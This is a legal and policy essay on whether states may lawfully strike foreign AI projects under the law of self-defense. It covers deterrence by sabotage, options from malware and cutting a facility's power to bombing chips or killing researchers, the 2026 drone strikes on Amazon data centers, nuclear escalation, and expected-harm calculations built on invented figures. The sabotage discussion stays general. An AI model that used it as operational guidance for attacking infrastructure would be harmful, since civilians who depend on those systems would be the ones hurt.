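The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen. The cyber estimate is the most relevant to Case A, where the feared attack is on computer networks. Taken together, the figures suggest that someone else would reach the same point three to ten months after a strike on the leading project.

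That range could be too short. The figures compare publicly available models, and a leading laboratory may have a stronger one it has not released. Developers who are behind also learn from the leader's products, so they might slow down if the leader were gone. Computing power is also more concentrated than the models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the estimated computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If superintelligence requires one of the largest clusters, few projects could take the place of one that a strike had destroyed.

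On the other hand, a given result takes fewer chips every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about three to a thousand a year, depending on the task and the level. These are prices for running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate. But a state that lost most of its chips could do more with the rest a year later. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

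If the threatened state fears superintelligence in anyone's hands, a strike delays the danger only until the damaged project recovers or the next developer catches up, whichever comes first. Suppose that in Case B the great power could resume training at its other sites after three months, and that the next developer was seven months behind. Destroying the three main sites would gain three months. Destroying all fourteen might set the great power back five years, but it would gain only seven months, because by then someone else would have the system. Any force used to set the project back more than seven months adds no delay, so it fails the amount-of-force test.

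A strike is more useful against a hostile government that is briefly ahead than against the risk that somebody, somewhere, will lose control of an AI. As Delaney notes, a country is exposed when its rival's AI is better than its own. If the host state in Case A lost its chips and downloaded an equally capable model eight months later, the threatened state could download it too and use it to defend its networks. Even a short delay could then remove most of the danger.

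### Whether delay is enough

The law of self-defense does not require force to remove a threat permanently. A navy that sinks an invasion fleet in harbor has averted the invasion, even if the enemy can build another fleet in three years. By the same reasoning, a strike that stops the training run in Case A could avert the imminent attack, even though the host state might try again.

The comparison works only if the delay changes something. The owner of a sunken fleet may lose the will to invade or fall from power, and the defender can fortify its beaches in the meantime. If the same attack is likely to follow a few months later and the defender will be no better prepared, the strike has only postponed the attack, and it is hard to see how it was necessary. The threatened state should therefore be able to name what will remove the danger and show that it can be done before the delay ends.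 In Case A, the threatened state might need five months to isolate the controls of its power grid, and the host state would probably need longer than that to replace 50,000 smuggled chips. In Case B, a mutual halt with inspections might take two years to negotiate. A three-month delay would be far too short, and the great power would be less inclined to negotiate after an attack on its territory.

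Supporters of MAIM do not always say what the delay is for. Delaney's six-month threshold is sensible for defining a forecast, but a six-month delay is not a defense in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give a better reason for delay in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They hope the threat of sabotage will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. But the open-weight figures suggest that one strike would not delay superintelligence by years unless very few other developers could take over, so the plan depends on further threats or strikes against the other developers.

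### Companies and their governments

The governments in Cases A and B run their own projects, so the projects' conduct counts as the states' own. A company's conduct usually does not count as a state's, but under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and had helped choose their targets. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because there was no proof that the United States had effectively controlled the operations in which they committed them.

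By that standard, a government might become responsible for a company's training run if its defense ministry ordered the run and told the engineers what to build. Licensing the data center, subsidizing the electricity or testing the finished model does not make it responsible. When the government is responsible, O'Meara would allow force against both the company and the state, within the usual limits on targets. If the company acts on its own, its government may still be breaking the law by knowingly letting it endanger other countries, but that breach does not make the government an attacker.

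Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state could use force against the company if the host state did not deal with it, but not against the host itself. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepted the doctrine. France rejected it for cyber operations in 2019. O'Meara finds too little state practice behind it to call it established law. Wilmshurst accepts it and would even allow force against the host government as far as needed to stop the attack. Her example is Afghanistan in 2001, where she thinks it was necessary to attack parts of the Taliban to prevent further attacks by Al Qaeda.

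The doctrine fits AI companies badly. Its supporters mostly have in mind armed groups in places where the government cannot or will not send the police. A functioning government can shut down an AI company with a court order, so the host is rarely unable to act. Unwillingness is harder to judge. In Case C, the host government might read the inspectors' report and conclude in good faith that the model is safe. It would then be disputing that an attack exists, which is different from sheltering people who everyone agrees are attackers. Rivals often disagree about the dangers of AI, and if disagreement counted as unwillingness, any government that feared an AI project could override the host's judgment that it was safe.

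Case C is the hardest of the three to justify, even if the doctrine is good law. The company does not intend to attack anyone, its campus is not a military target, and its government has offered to cooperate. Destroying the campus might not end the project, because the company rents computing power in two other countries. The threatened state would have to show separately that each of those governments was unwilling or unable to close the company's accounts.

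### From sabotage to regime change

If the threatened state has a lawful target, it must use the least force that will work. The mildest operation that still counts as a strike is probably malware that wrecks equipment, such as a data center's cooling system. Such malware could be necessary if gentler hacking would interrupt the training run for only a few days and the state needed a delay of several months. But the malware must stay on its target. O'Meara thinks that a worm that copies itself from network to network will usually fail the necessity requirement, because a state cannot direct it at the attacker alone. Containing the malware matters most in Case B, where the data centers used for training also process bank payments and hospital records. Malware that kept damaging government computers after training had stopped would no longer have a defensive purpose.

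Cutting the power is the next option. Fifty thousand AI chips and their cooling might draw about 70 megawatts, so the factory in Case A could not operate for long without an outside supply. Engineers can repair a cut line within days, but large transformers are built to order and can take a year or more to arrive. Destroying the transformer that serves only the factory might therefore stop the run for as long as destroying the building would, and it would be the better choice unless the host state had a spare. Blacking out the town to turn its people against their government would be punishment rather than self-defense.

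Bombing the chips becomes necessary if the host state can restore power too quickly. In Case A, this is probably the most force the threat could require. The chips were difficult to smuggle in, and without them the project cannot finish training.

In Case B, bombing one cluster would achieve almost nothing, because the great power could continue elsewhere. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither country could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a limited strike would not avert the danger, and an effective one would be a war so large that the balance-of-harm test could hardly allow it. There may therefore be no lawful amount of force that would work. A government cannot avoid this problem by starting with a limited strike and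 expanding it when it fails, because it could foresee that the limited strike would not be enough.

Destroying chip factories is even harder to connect with an imminent attack. A factory takes months to turn a silicon wafer into finished chips, and the project already has the chips it needs for the current run. The most advanced factories are often in a third country that has attacked nobody. In a long war, a defender may bomb arms factories because the enemy will use the weapons they produce against it. A threatened state could make a similar argument if it was already fighting a lawful war and a factory in enemy territory was replacing chips the state had destroyed. Without such a war, an attack on a chip factory is purely preventive, and so unlawful.

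Delaney's list of possible measures includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, which he places below missile strikes in severity. The assassinations are harder to defend in law, even though a missile may well kill more people. Most researchers are civilians, whom humanitarian law protects from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance treats designing weapons as generally too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation. Some of the experts the committee consulted doubted that this applied to scientists whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

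That exception might apply to one engineer who alone knew how to complete a system that would be used in an attack within days. It does not fit a field in which thousands of people understand the main methods. Killing a dozen of them would slow the project only slightly, because colleagues could replace them. A campaign of killing large enough to make a lasting difference would be aimed at preventing work the researchers might do in later years and at frightening others out of the field.

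Removing a government is the most extreme use of force. It could be necessary if a regime was bent on attack, resumed its project after every strike and rejected every settlement, so that nothing less would stop it. The Allies occupied Germany in 1945 after a war of that kind. An AI project gives much less reason for regime change, because a new government would inherit the engineers, the weights and quite possibly the same desire to be first. The threatened state would then need to occupy the country to keep it from resuming the project. In Case A, six weeks of evidence about one converted factory could not justify an occupation, and in Case B an occupation would mean nuclear war.

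### When the force must stop

Once a state has ended or averted the attack, it must stop using force, even if it could easily do more damage and the other government is as hostile as before. If the host state in Case A shut down the run after a first strike on the building's power transformer and let neutral inspectors seal the chips, the threatened state could not bomb the building the next day to make sure the run did not restart.

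This point is easy to recognize when an invading army goes home, but much harder when the threat is partly knowledge. The engineers in Case A will still know how to train the model after the chips are gone, and one of them may have a copy of the weights at home. If the threatened state were allowed to fight until nobody could build a superintelligence, it could fight indefinitely and in many countries.

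A more workable limit would allow force only while the host state can still carry out the attack that was imminent. The right to use force ends once the host state has lost the chips and cannot get a comparable cluster soon, even though the knowledge remains. If intelligence agencies find a new cluster two years later, the threatened state must make its case again, starting with a demand and a request for inspection. But it may not find a new cluster in time, particularly if the host state needs far fewer chips by then. The threatened state would have to accept that risk, as countries do when a defeated enemy keeps its officers and factories.

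The state also has to decide when to stop without knowing what it has destroyed. O'Meara advises governments responding to a cyberattack to limit their first operations until they understand the full threat, because a larger response may turn out to have been disproportionate. The same advice suits a strike on an AI project. The state could destroy the electrical transformer, watch what the host does, and attack the chips only if training is about to resume. It could also announce at the start exactly what would end the operation, such as the host handing the chips to a neutral country. The host would then have a way to stop the bombing, and other governments could tell whether the attacker had gone beyond its stated aim.

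A state that fears superintelligence in anyone's hands would have no natural stopping point, even after a successful strike. The next developer is three to ten months behind, so the state would soon face the same choice about another project, perhaps in a friendly country, and then another. Each strike might look limited, but together they would amount to a worldwide ban enforced by bombing, which only the Security Council could authorize.

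### The dispute over MAIM

Several of these problems arise in the debate over whether threatening sabotage in advance is proportionate. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research institute RAND criticized Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively. In their view, a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power, and its threat can be proportionate because the other state is seeking complete power and might escape nuclear deterrence.

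The reply is partly persuasive. If superintelligence would let one country subjugate the others, destroying a few buildings to prevent that is not obviously excessive. Calling only the threat coercive is also odd, since the project itself could force other countries to obey. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to begin with mild measures and escalate only if these fail, which fits the amount-of-force test better than an immediate missile attack would.

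Hendrycks and Khoja weigh the sabotage against the importance of what a rival might gain, which is only part of the legal question. A state may not use force merely to preserve a balance of power, however much it stands to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that a bid for dominance can be treated as an act of war. They also concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They may be right, but a state that strikes before that happens will be judged by existing norms.

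One critic argued that AI systems that do AI research without human help could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. The same timeline would also leave time for inspections and a negotiated pause, which weakens the claim that force would be necessary.

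They also suggest that if a rival protects its data centers against sabotage and refuses to negotiate, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". The refusal to negotiate is some evidence of such intentions, but the protection isn't, because any government would protect its data centers after hearing threats to destroy them, even one that wanted superintelligence only for medicine. In Case B, the great power began its underground site while offering to discuss a mutual halt, and the digging alone shows very little about its plans.

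Secrecy is another problem, because a government that wrecks a power plant and denies it cannot make the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires, and nobody can check whether it used more force than it needed. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, since the risk can deter a project either way.

The critics at RAND object instead that the threat would not work. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so there would be no clear moment to attack. Rivals watching each other for such a moment could start a war by mistake. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its society and data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,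 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient to make conflict less attractive.

Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress could be wrong. If AI takes over its own development and one country gains a large lead within a few months, a promise not to attack would be difficult to keep, and sturdier power grids might not protect the country that fell behind. But as countries disperse and protect their data centers, a limited strike becomes less likely to stop a project. A state that still wants to stop one by force will need a much larger attack, which is harder to justify as proportionate.

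## The harm a strike on an AI facility would do

The balance-of-harm test requires a government to estimate the damage its strike would do and compare it with the catastrophe it fears. The damage is easier to estimate, because people know much more about the effects of bombing buildings than about superintelligence. But lawyers have not agreed on everything the estimate should include, and the worst harm might come from the host state's response.

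### Which harms count

Under any version of the balance-of-harm test, deaths, injuries and physical destruction in the host state count as harm. Military losses count too. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice took account of the two frigates that American forces destroyed, although warships are lawful targets in war. The Chatham House principles also include economic damage, so if a strike in Case B stopped bank payments for a week, the cost to businesses would count even if nobody was hurt.

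Less authority supports counting harm beyond the host state. O'Meara includes the interests of other countries, and Wilmshurst's wording is broad enough to cover them, but the Court has never decided a case on this ground. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court told states to consider the environment and the risk of escalation, but did not say how much weight to give either. Kretzmer suggests that the law is so undeveloped because lawyers have paid little attention to weighing harm against benefit in jus ad bellum, apparently because they assume that the question belongs only to humanitarian law.

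*Strategic Proportionality* notes that the law of self-defense and humanitarian law both try to limit destruction, especially for civilians. But humanitarian law judges each attack separately and does not count dead soldiers or lost income. Suppose that in Case B an attack on each of the fourteen data centers would kill about 30 civilians. A commander might reasonably accept 30 deaths each time. Under the law of self-defense, the government would still have to justify all 420 deaths, along with the dead soldiers and the frozen bank payments.

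Governments also disagree about how humanitarian law applies to a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, so the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count it. Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object", which affects whether destroying a hospital's records counts as damage. These disputes should matter much less in the law of self-defense. If economic damage counts there, the threatened state has to include ruined servers and lost records however they are resolved.

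### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence of how a strike on a data center affects its users comes from Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran was fighting a war that had begun the day before and was not trying to stop an AI project. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to businesses and governments. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the strikes the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such commercial data centers.

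Drones hit two AWS buildings in the UAE directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said that the strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and that water used to fight the fires did further damage (quoted in Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*).

After Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call center soon stopped working. The bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" and sent customers with urgent business to its branches. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* pointed out that this was little help to the thousands of manual workers who depend on their phones to get their wages and send money home. Several other large banks had temporary interruptions, according to The National's *Drone strikes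 damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026). Payment companies also had outages, as did Careem, a ride and food delivery app. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Careem was fully running again by March 3.

The damage was worse than it first appeared. Amazon had estimated that it would take at least a day to restore power and connections fully, and *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as apparently localized and limited. At the end of April, the company still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026). On September 15, it announced that some customers' data was permanently lost.

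The way Amazon arranges its data centers explains why some customers recovered within days and others never did. It divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. In the UAE, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. This defeated the usual recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline. Amazon says that most customers moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers who kept their data only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE's zones, lost it.

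Redundancy worked for most users, and losing the services that failed was mostly an inconvenience for a few days, which could somewhat reassure a government that wanted to bomb a data center. But damage to just three buildings caused permanent losses, and a state trying to stop an AI project would probably hit its targets harder than Iran did. Planners should also be cautious about early damage estimates, because one made in the first week would have missed the worst of the damage.

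Other users could suffer much more than bank customers. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, point out that data centers can run software for desalination, electricity and transport, and that hospitals may store patient records in them. Aid agencies use the same cloud services to organize relief, so an attack may weaken the response to the suffering it causes. Moffet and Travers do not show that the March strikes shut a hospital or a water plant. A government considering a strike would have to find out which services its own target supported.

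### Shared sites and dedicated training sites

An AI developer may train a model in the same building that handles hospital records because sharing is cheaper. A cloud company can spread the cost of land, power and network connections over thousands of customers, and rent out chips that would otherwise sit idle. Its software also moves work between buildings according to demand. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell what a particular site is processing at a given moment, which makes the civilian harm from a strike difficult to predict, as Buzatu (2026) explains in *Bombing Clouds*. A spy might learn that a building is training a dangerous model but not know a month later that it also runs the region's ambulance dispatch.

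At a dedicated training site, by contrast, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so the developer reserves them for training and packs them close together. They don't need to be near users, so the site can stand wherever there is land and electricity. Destroying it would immediately harm the people inside, the owner and perhaps the neighbors who share its power supply, but it would not stop banks from working. After training, though, the developer may use the same chips to run the finished model for paying customers, and a strike could then harm those customers too.

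Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to be built far from cities. Delaney argues that anyone who wants MAIM to work should also keep them away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. This would reduce the harm from any one strike, but it would also make strikes easier to justify and therefore more tempting, which is a drawback for anyone who wants no strikes at all.

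Moffet and Travers think states already have a duty to separate military computing from civilian computing, much as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. If the great power in Case B has neglected that duty, it shares the blame for the danger to its hospitals. But the threatened state must still count the harm to the patients, who have done nothing wrong.

Backups make the harm even harder to estimate, because the same building may hold backups of both a hospital's records and the AI model. An attacker who wants to be sure of stopping the project has to destroy the model's backups, and may destroy the hospital's with them. Civilian harm then grows faster than the number of buildings destroyed, because customers lose the copies they would have used to recover. In the Gulf, customers could recover because Amazon's other regions were intact.

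### Escalation and nuclear risk

A strike on another state's territory would usually start an armed conflict, even if the attacker meant to stop after one night. Klonowska and Schmitt observe that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started such conflicts. The host state's forces could then attack the attacker's military targets without violating humanitarian law, whoever was to blame for the conflict.

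Critics of MAIM doubt that two nuclear powers could keep such a conflict small. Wildeford and Delaney note that, under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore risk nuclear war even if it only hacked an American AI project, and using missiles would be more dangerous still. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In Delaney's view, AI data centers are so closely tied to economic and military power that a government could mistake a limited attack on them for the start of a larger one. In Case B, where the data centers handle military logistics, the great power's generals would find their supply system failing and would have to guess why.

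Wildeford and Delaney, like Mazarr, think AI advances too gradually to offer a clear red line, so a developer may not know which step will provoke an attack. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on their essay, proposed drawing the line at setting thousands of AI systems to do AI research with no human involvement. Diplomats could agree on further lines as the technology changed. Delaney adds that states can signal their limits by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile.

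These answers reduce the danger of a surprise. They work less well when a government doubts that a threat is serious. They also work less well when hackers conceal who they are, because a victim who can't tell who sent a warning doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more doubtful that a great power would strike at all, but no less worried about the consequences. They note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but give several reasons why this might not happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's program. Citing work that includes a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, they also find it hard to imagine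 the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

But they think this restraint could fail if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a shift in power smaller than the one some people expect superintelligence to cause. Rendall and colleagues also explain why leaders might misjudge that risk. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. If each side feared that AI could help the other find its submarines and mobile launchers, it might fire early in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

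Rendall and colleagues predict behavior and do not discuss proportionality, but their analysis is relevant to the balance-of-harm test because it suggests that a strike is most likely when it is most dangerous. A government convinced that its rival was weeks from permanent dominance would have the strongest motive to attack, and the rival would have little time to judge whether the attack was limited.

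Some conceivable attacks would do enormous harm even if no one retaliated. Delaney's list of possible measures ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage electronics across the continent. He considers the extreme measures much less likely than hacking. A high-altitude nuclear explosion seems very unlikely to pass the balance-of-harm test, since it would disable power grids serving hundreds of millions of people to reach a few data centers.

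### Whether retaliation counts against the defender

If a strike is lawful self-defense, the host state cannot claim self-defense to justify striking back. When the threatened state adds up the harm from its strike, should it include the people whom the host state would unlawfully kill in response?

One answer is that harm from the host state's retaliation should not count, because that state chooses to retaliate and is responsible for doing so. If it did count, a government could make a strike disproportionate by threatening to massacre people in response. That would give the most ruthless governments the best legal protection and encourage such threats.

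The opposite answer is that harm from retaliation counts. In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes proportionality as a comparison between the consequences of defending oneself and those of submitting. He is writing about ethics rather than law, but on that description retaliation would seem to belong in the comparison, since it would not happen if the state did nothing. The Court's remark about escalation in the nuclear weapons opinion also suggests that retaliation counts. A nuclear exchange requires someone to fire back, and the Court did not tell states to ignore that risk whenever firing back would be illegal.

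The case for counting retaliation is stronger, especially when it falls on other countries. Iran hit Amazon's buildings while retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign, and the Gulf states became targets because they hosted American bases. Iran is responsible for its own strikes. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no military use, and Moffet and Travers think they were probably war crimes. But a bank customer in Dubai had no part in the decision to attack Iran, and American planners could foresee that Iran would strike its neighbors. They could have weighed that danger without accepting blame for what Iran did.

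Even if harm from retaliation counts in judging proportionality, ruthless governments could not necessarily make self-defense unlawful by threatening to retaliate. A country facing invasion has so much to lose by submitting that such threats would seldom make its defense excessive. Lawyers could also give harm from retaliation less weight than harm the defender does directly, though there is no agreement on how much less.

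The argument for ignoring retaliation is also weak when a state strikes first, because it depends on the strike being lawful, which the host state would deny. In Case B, the threatened state has not yet tested the great power's offer to discuss a mutual halt, so its strike would be unlawful and the great power could respond in self-defense. A government therefore cannot leave the response out of its estimate by assuming that its strike would be lawful.

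### The harm in the three cases

A strike in Case A would do the least harm. The site serves no outside customers, as far as the threatened state knows, and the town is well outside the blast. A daytime attack without warning could kill many of the 200 staff, while an attack at night after an hour's warning might kill very few. The host could not move its 50,000 chips in that hour, but an engineer could leave with a copy of the weights. If the chips cost around $30,000 each, the host would lose about $1.5 billion. The harm would rise sharply if the threatened state also hit the power station that supplies the town's hospital.

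Even without nuclear weapons, the host state in Case A could retaliate. It might attack the threatened state's power grid with whatever version of the model survived, and a powerful ally might come to its aid.

A strike in Case C would endanger many more people. The campus employs 3,000 people, so even a night attack could kill a large shift and send debris into nearby streets. To stop the project completely, the threatened state might also have to strike the sites in two other countries where the company rents computing power. These are likely to be shared cloud sites, like the ones in the Gulf, that also serve many customers with no connection to the company. Three governments would then have a grievance, including one that had offered to let foreign experts in. Other states might conclude that cooperating with inspectors only helps an attacker choose its targets.

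In Case B, the harm depends heavily on how many sites the threatened state attacks. If it destroyed the three that do most of the training, the other eleven could take over some of the hospital and banking work, though judging by the Gulf strikes, users without good backups would lose data permanently. If it destroyed all fourteen, no other site in the project's network could run those services. Hospitals that could not legally store patient records abroad might have no copies left. The state would also bomb the edges of five major cities and probably kill the soldiers operating the air defenses.

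Even that harm could be small compared with the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the strike had a one percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 50 million people. The expected death toll would be 500,000, far more than the bombs themselves would probably kill. Both numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. But the threatened state wants other governments to take an uncertain AI catastrophe seriously, so it cannot dismiss the risk of nuclear war for being uncertain.

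## Weighing that harm against an uncertain catastrophe

Under the balance-of-harm test, the damage from a strike must not be excessive in relation to "the harm expected from the attack". This test is fairly easy to apply when an army is massing at the border, because the attack is close to certain and its likely effects are familiar. It is much harder to apply to a superintelligence that may never exist and could be harmless, but might kill everyone.

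### Two readings of the test

On one reading, close to Lowe's wording in his answer to Wilmshurst, a government assumes that the attack it fears will succeed and compares the resulting harm with the damage from its own strike. If the feared event is human extinction, about eight billion people would die. A strike that killed 200 people would do far less harm than that, and so would one that was certain to start a nuclear war that killed a billion. Almost any strike on a superintelligence project would pass this test, however unlikely the catastrophe.

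Lowe probably did not intend this. In his example of the uninhabited island, the only open question is whether the island is worth the bombing. He was also writing about imminent attacks, and the imminence requirement normally rules out remote dangers before anyone considers proportionality.

There is some case for ignoring probability when the person harmed in self-defense is responsible for the danger. If a gunman has one chance in twenty of hitting his victim, the victim may still shoot him, and nobody would count the threat as a twentieth of a death. But the victim may not fire through a crowd to stop him, and many of the people a strike on a data center would kill are more like the crowd.

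On the other reading, the government discounts the harm by the chance it will occur. Blum and Luban (2014), in *Unsatisfying Wars*, quote the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who thought a state's right to forestall a danger grew with both its probability and its seriousness. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, defines expected harm as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. He thinks this discount is one reason a war against a speculative threat is so hard to justify as proportionate.

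The International Court of Justice has never chosen between the readings. The discounted one seems better, because otherwise a government could justify the same bombing whether it considered the danger certain or a thousand times less likely. It also fits the answer Malcolm Shaw of the University of Leicester gave to Wilmshurst. Shaw would measure a response against the "totality of the threat", on a realistic analysis, which has to include how likely the threat is.

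Discounting does not always favor waiting. McMahan imagines a man whose illness will paralyze him in about a week. An enemy has threatened to kill him once he is paralyzed, and has worked out the details in a diary. The police do not believe the victim, and only one hospital can keep him alive. The attack is very likely but not imminent, and McMahan thinks it is permissible for the victim to kill his enemy first. Case A is somewhat similar, since the intercepted messages resemble the diary and losing its air defenses would leave the threatened state close to helpless. But the officials in Case A have only discussed an attack, whereas the victim's enemy has decided to carry one out.

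### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the discounted reading involves. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no court uses such a formula. A strike passes if

(p − q)H > C + eW

where:

- p is the chance of catastrophe without the strike, and q is the chance with it;
- H is the number of people the catastrophe would kill;
- C is the number the strike itself would kill;
- e is the chance that the strike leads to a wider war, and W is the number that war would kill.

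Suppose the threatened state in Case B fears extinction, so H is 8 billion. Its strike would kill 200 people and carry a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. The expected deaths from the strike are about 20 million, nearly all of them from the risk of war. If the strike cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it averts 80 million expected deaths and passes easily, but if it cuts the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it averts 8 million and fails. It breaks even at a cut of about a quarter of a percentage point.

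The result therefore depends on how much the strike reduces the risk. Everyone who fears extinction can put the same 8 billion lives into the formula, so that number can't be used to tell a useful strike from a useless one. A high risk is not enough either. A strike that lowered the chance of extinction from 90 percent to 89.9 percent would fail, while one that lowered it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would pass.

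People who argue for strikes tend to focus on p, the chance that superintelligence will end in disaster, but they also need to estimate q. In Case B, another developer might build the same system seven months after the strike. If that system would be just as dangerous, the strike reduces the risk only if something useful happens in those seven months. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent whoever builds the system, and the delay gives governments a 5 percent chance of agreeing on a lasting halt that removes the danger. The strike then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is enough to pass. If the chance of an agreement is only 1 percent, the strike fails because it lowers the risk by just a tenth of a point.

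The strike could also make catastrophe more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence encourages secrecy and leaves less time for safety research. A great power rebuilding its project after an attack would have strong reasons to hide it and to hurry. In that case q would be higher than p, and no number of lives at stake could justify the strike.

Whether a strike is proportionate can also depend heavily on the period over which a government measures the risk. A strike might cut the chance of catastrophe in the next year from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, but the chance over twenty years only from 20 percent to 19.9 percent. It would then pass the proportionality test over one year but fail it over twenty. The longer period is more informative if the danger will return, although even a short postponement gives people extra months of life, which a count of deaths leaves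 out. A government that quotes only the one-year figure should explain why the danger will be gone by the second year.

Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Expected deaths from the strike | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 million | 0.25 points |
| 10 percent chance of the same war | 100 million | 1.25 points |
| 1 percent chance of a war that kills 50 million | 500,000 | 0.006 points |
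| As above, but counting only the lives of the threatened state's own 60 million people as saved | 20 million | 33 points |

The last row raises an unsettled legal question. Wilmshurst requires a threat to the defending state, but her balance-of-harm test does not specify whose harm counts. If the threatened state must count the foreigners its strike might kill, it seems fair to let it count those the strike might save. But their governments may not want its protection, and under the Nicaragua judgment a state cannot claim to defend other states that have not asked for help.

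### Small probabilities

Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost anything if the feared disaster is large enough. Suppose a strike in Case A, where the host state has no nuclear weapons, would kill 50 people and carry a 5 percent chance of a conventional war that killed 20,000. The expected deaths would be 1,050. If the feared harm were extinction, the reasoning would permit the strike even if the strike reduced the risk by only one in seven million, which no intelligence agency could distinguish from zero. A government could use the same argument to justify bombing a foreign virus laboratory, or almost any large data center. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else.

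The problem gets worse if H includes people who have not been born. Extinction would prevent all future generations, so some philosophers would put H in the trillions or higher. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court mentioned "generations unborn" to explain why the environment matters, but it did not suggest that a state may count them when deciding how many living people it can kill.

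One answer is that a strike could also slightly raise the risk of extinction. Bombing even a small state could lead to a world war or push several countries into reckless secret AI projects. If such effects raised the risk of extinction by one in seven million, they would cancel the strike's whole benefit. With risks this small, nobody can tell whether the strike makes extinction more or less likely, so a government cannot honestly say that it is proportionate.

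Supporters of strikes can also answer that their case does not rely on tiny probabilities. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They think even someone who considers the warnings probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

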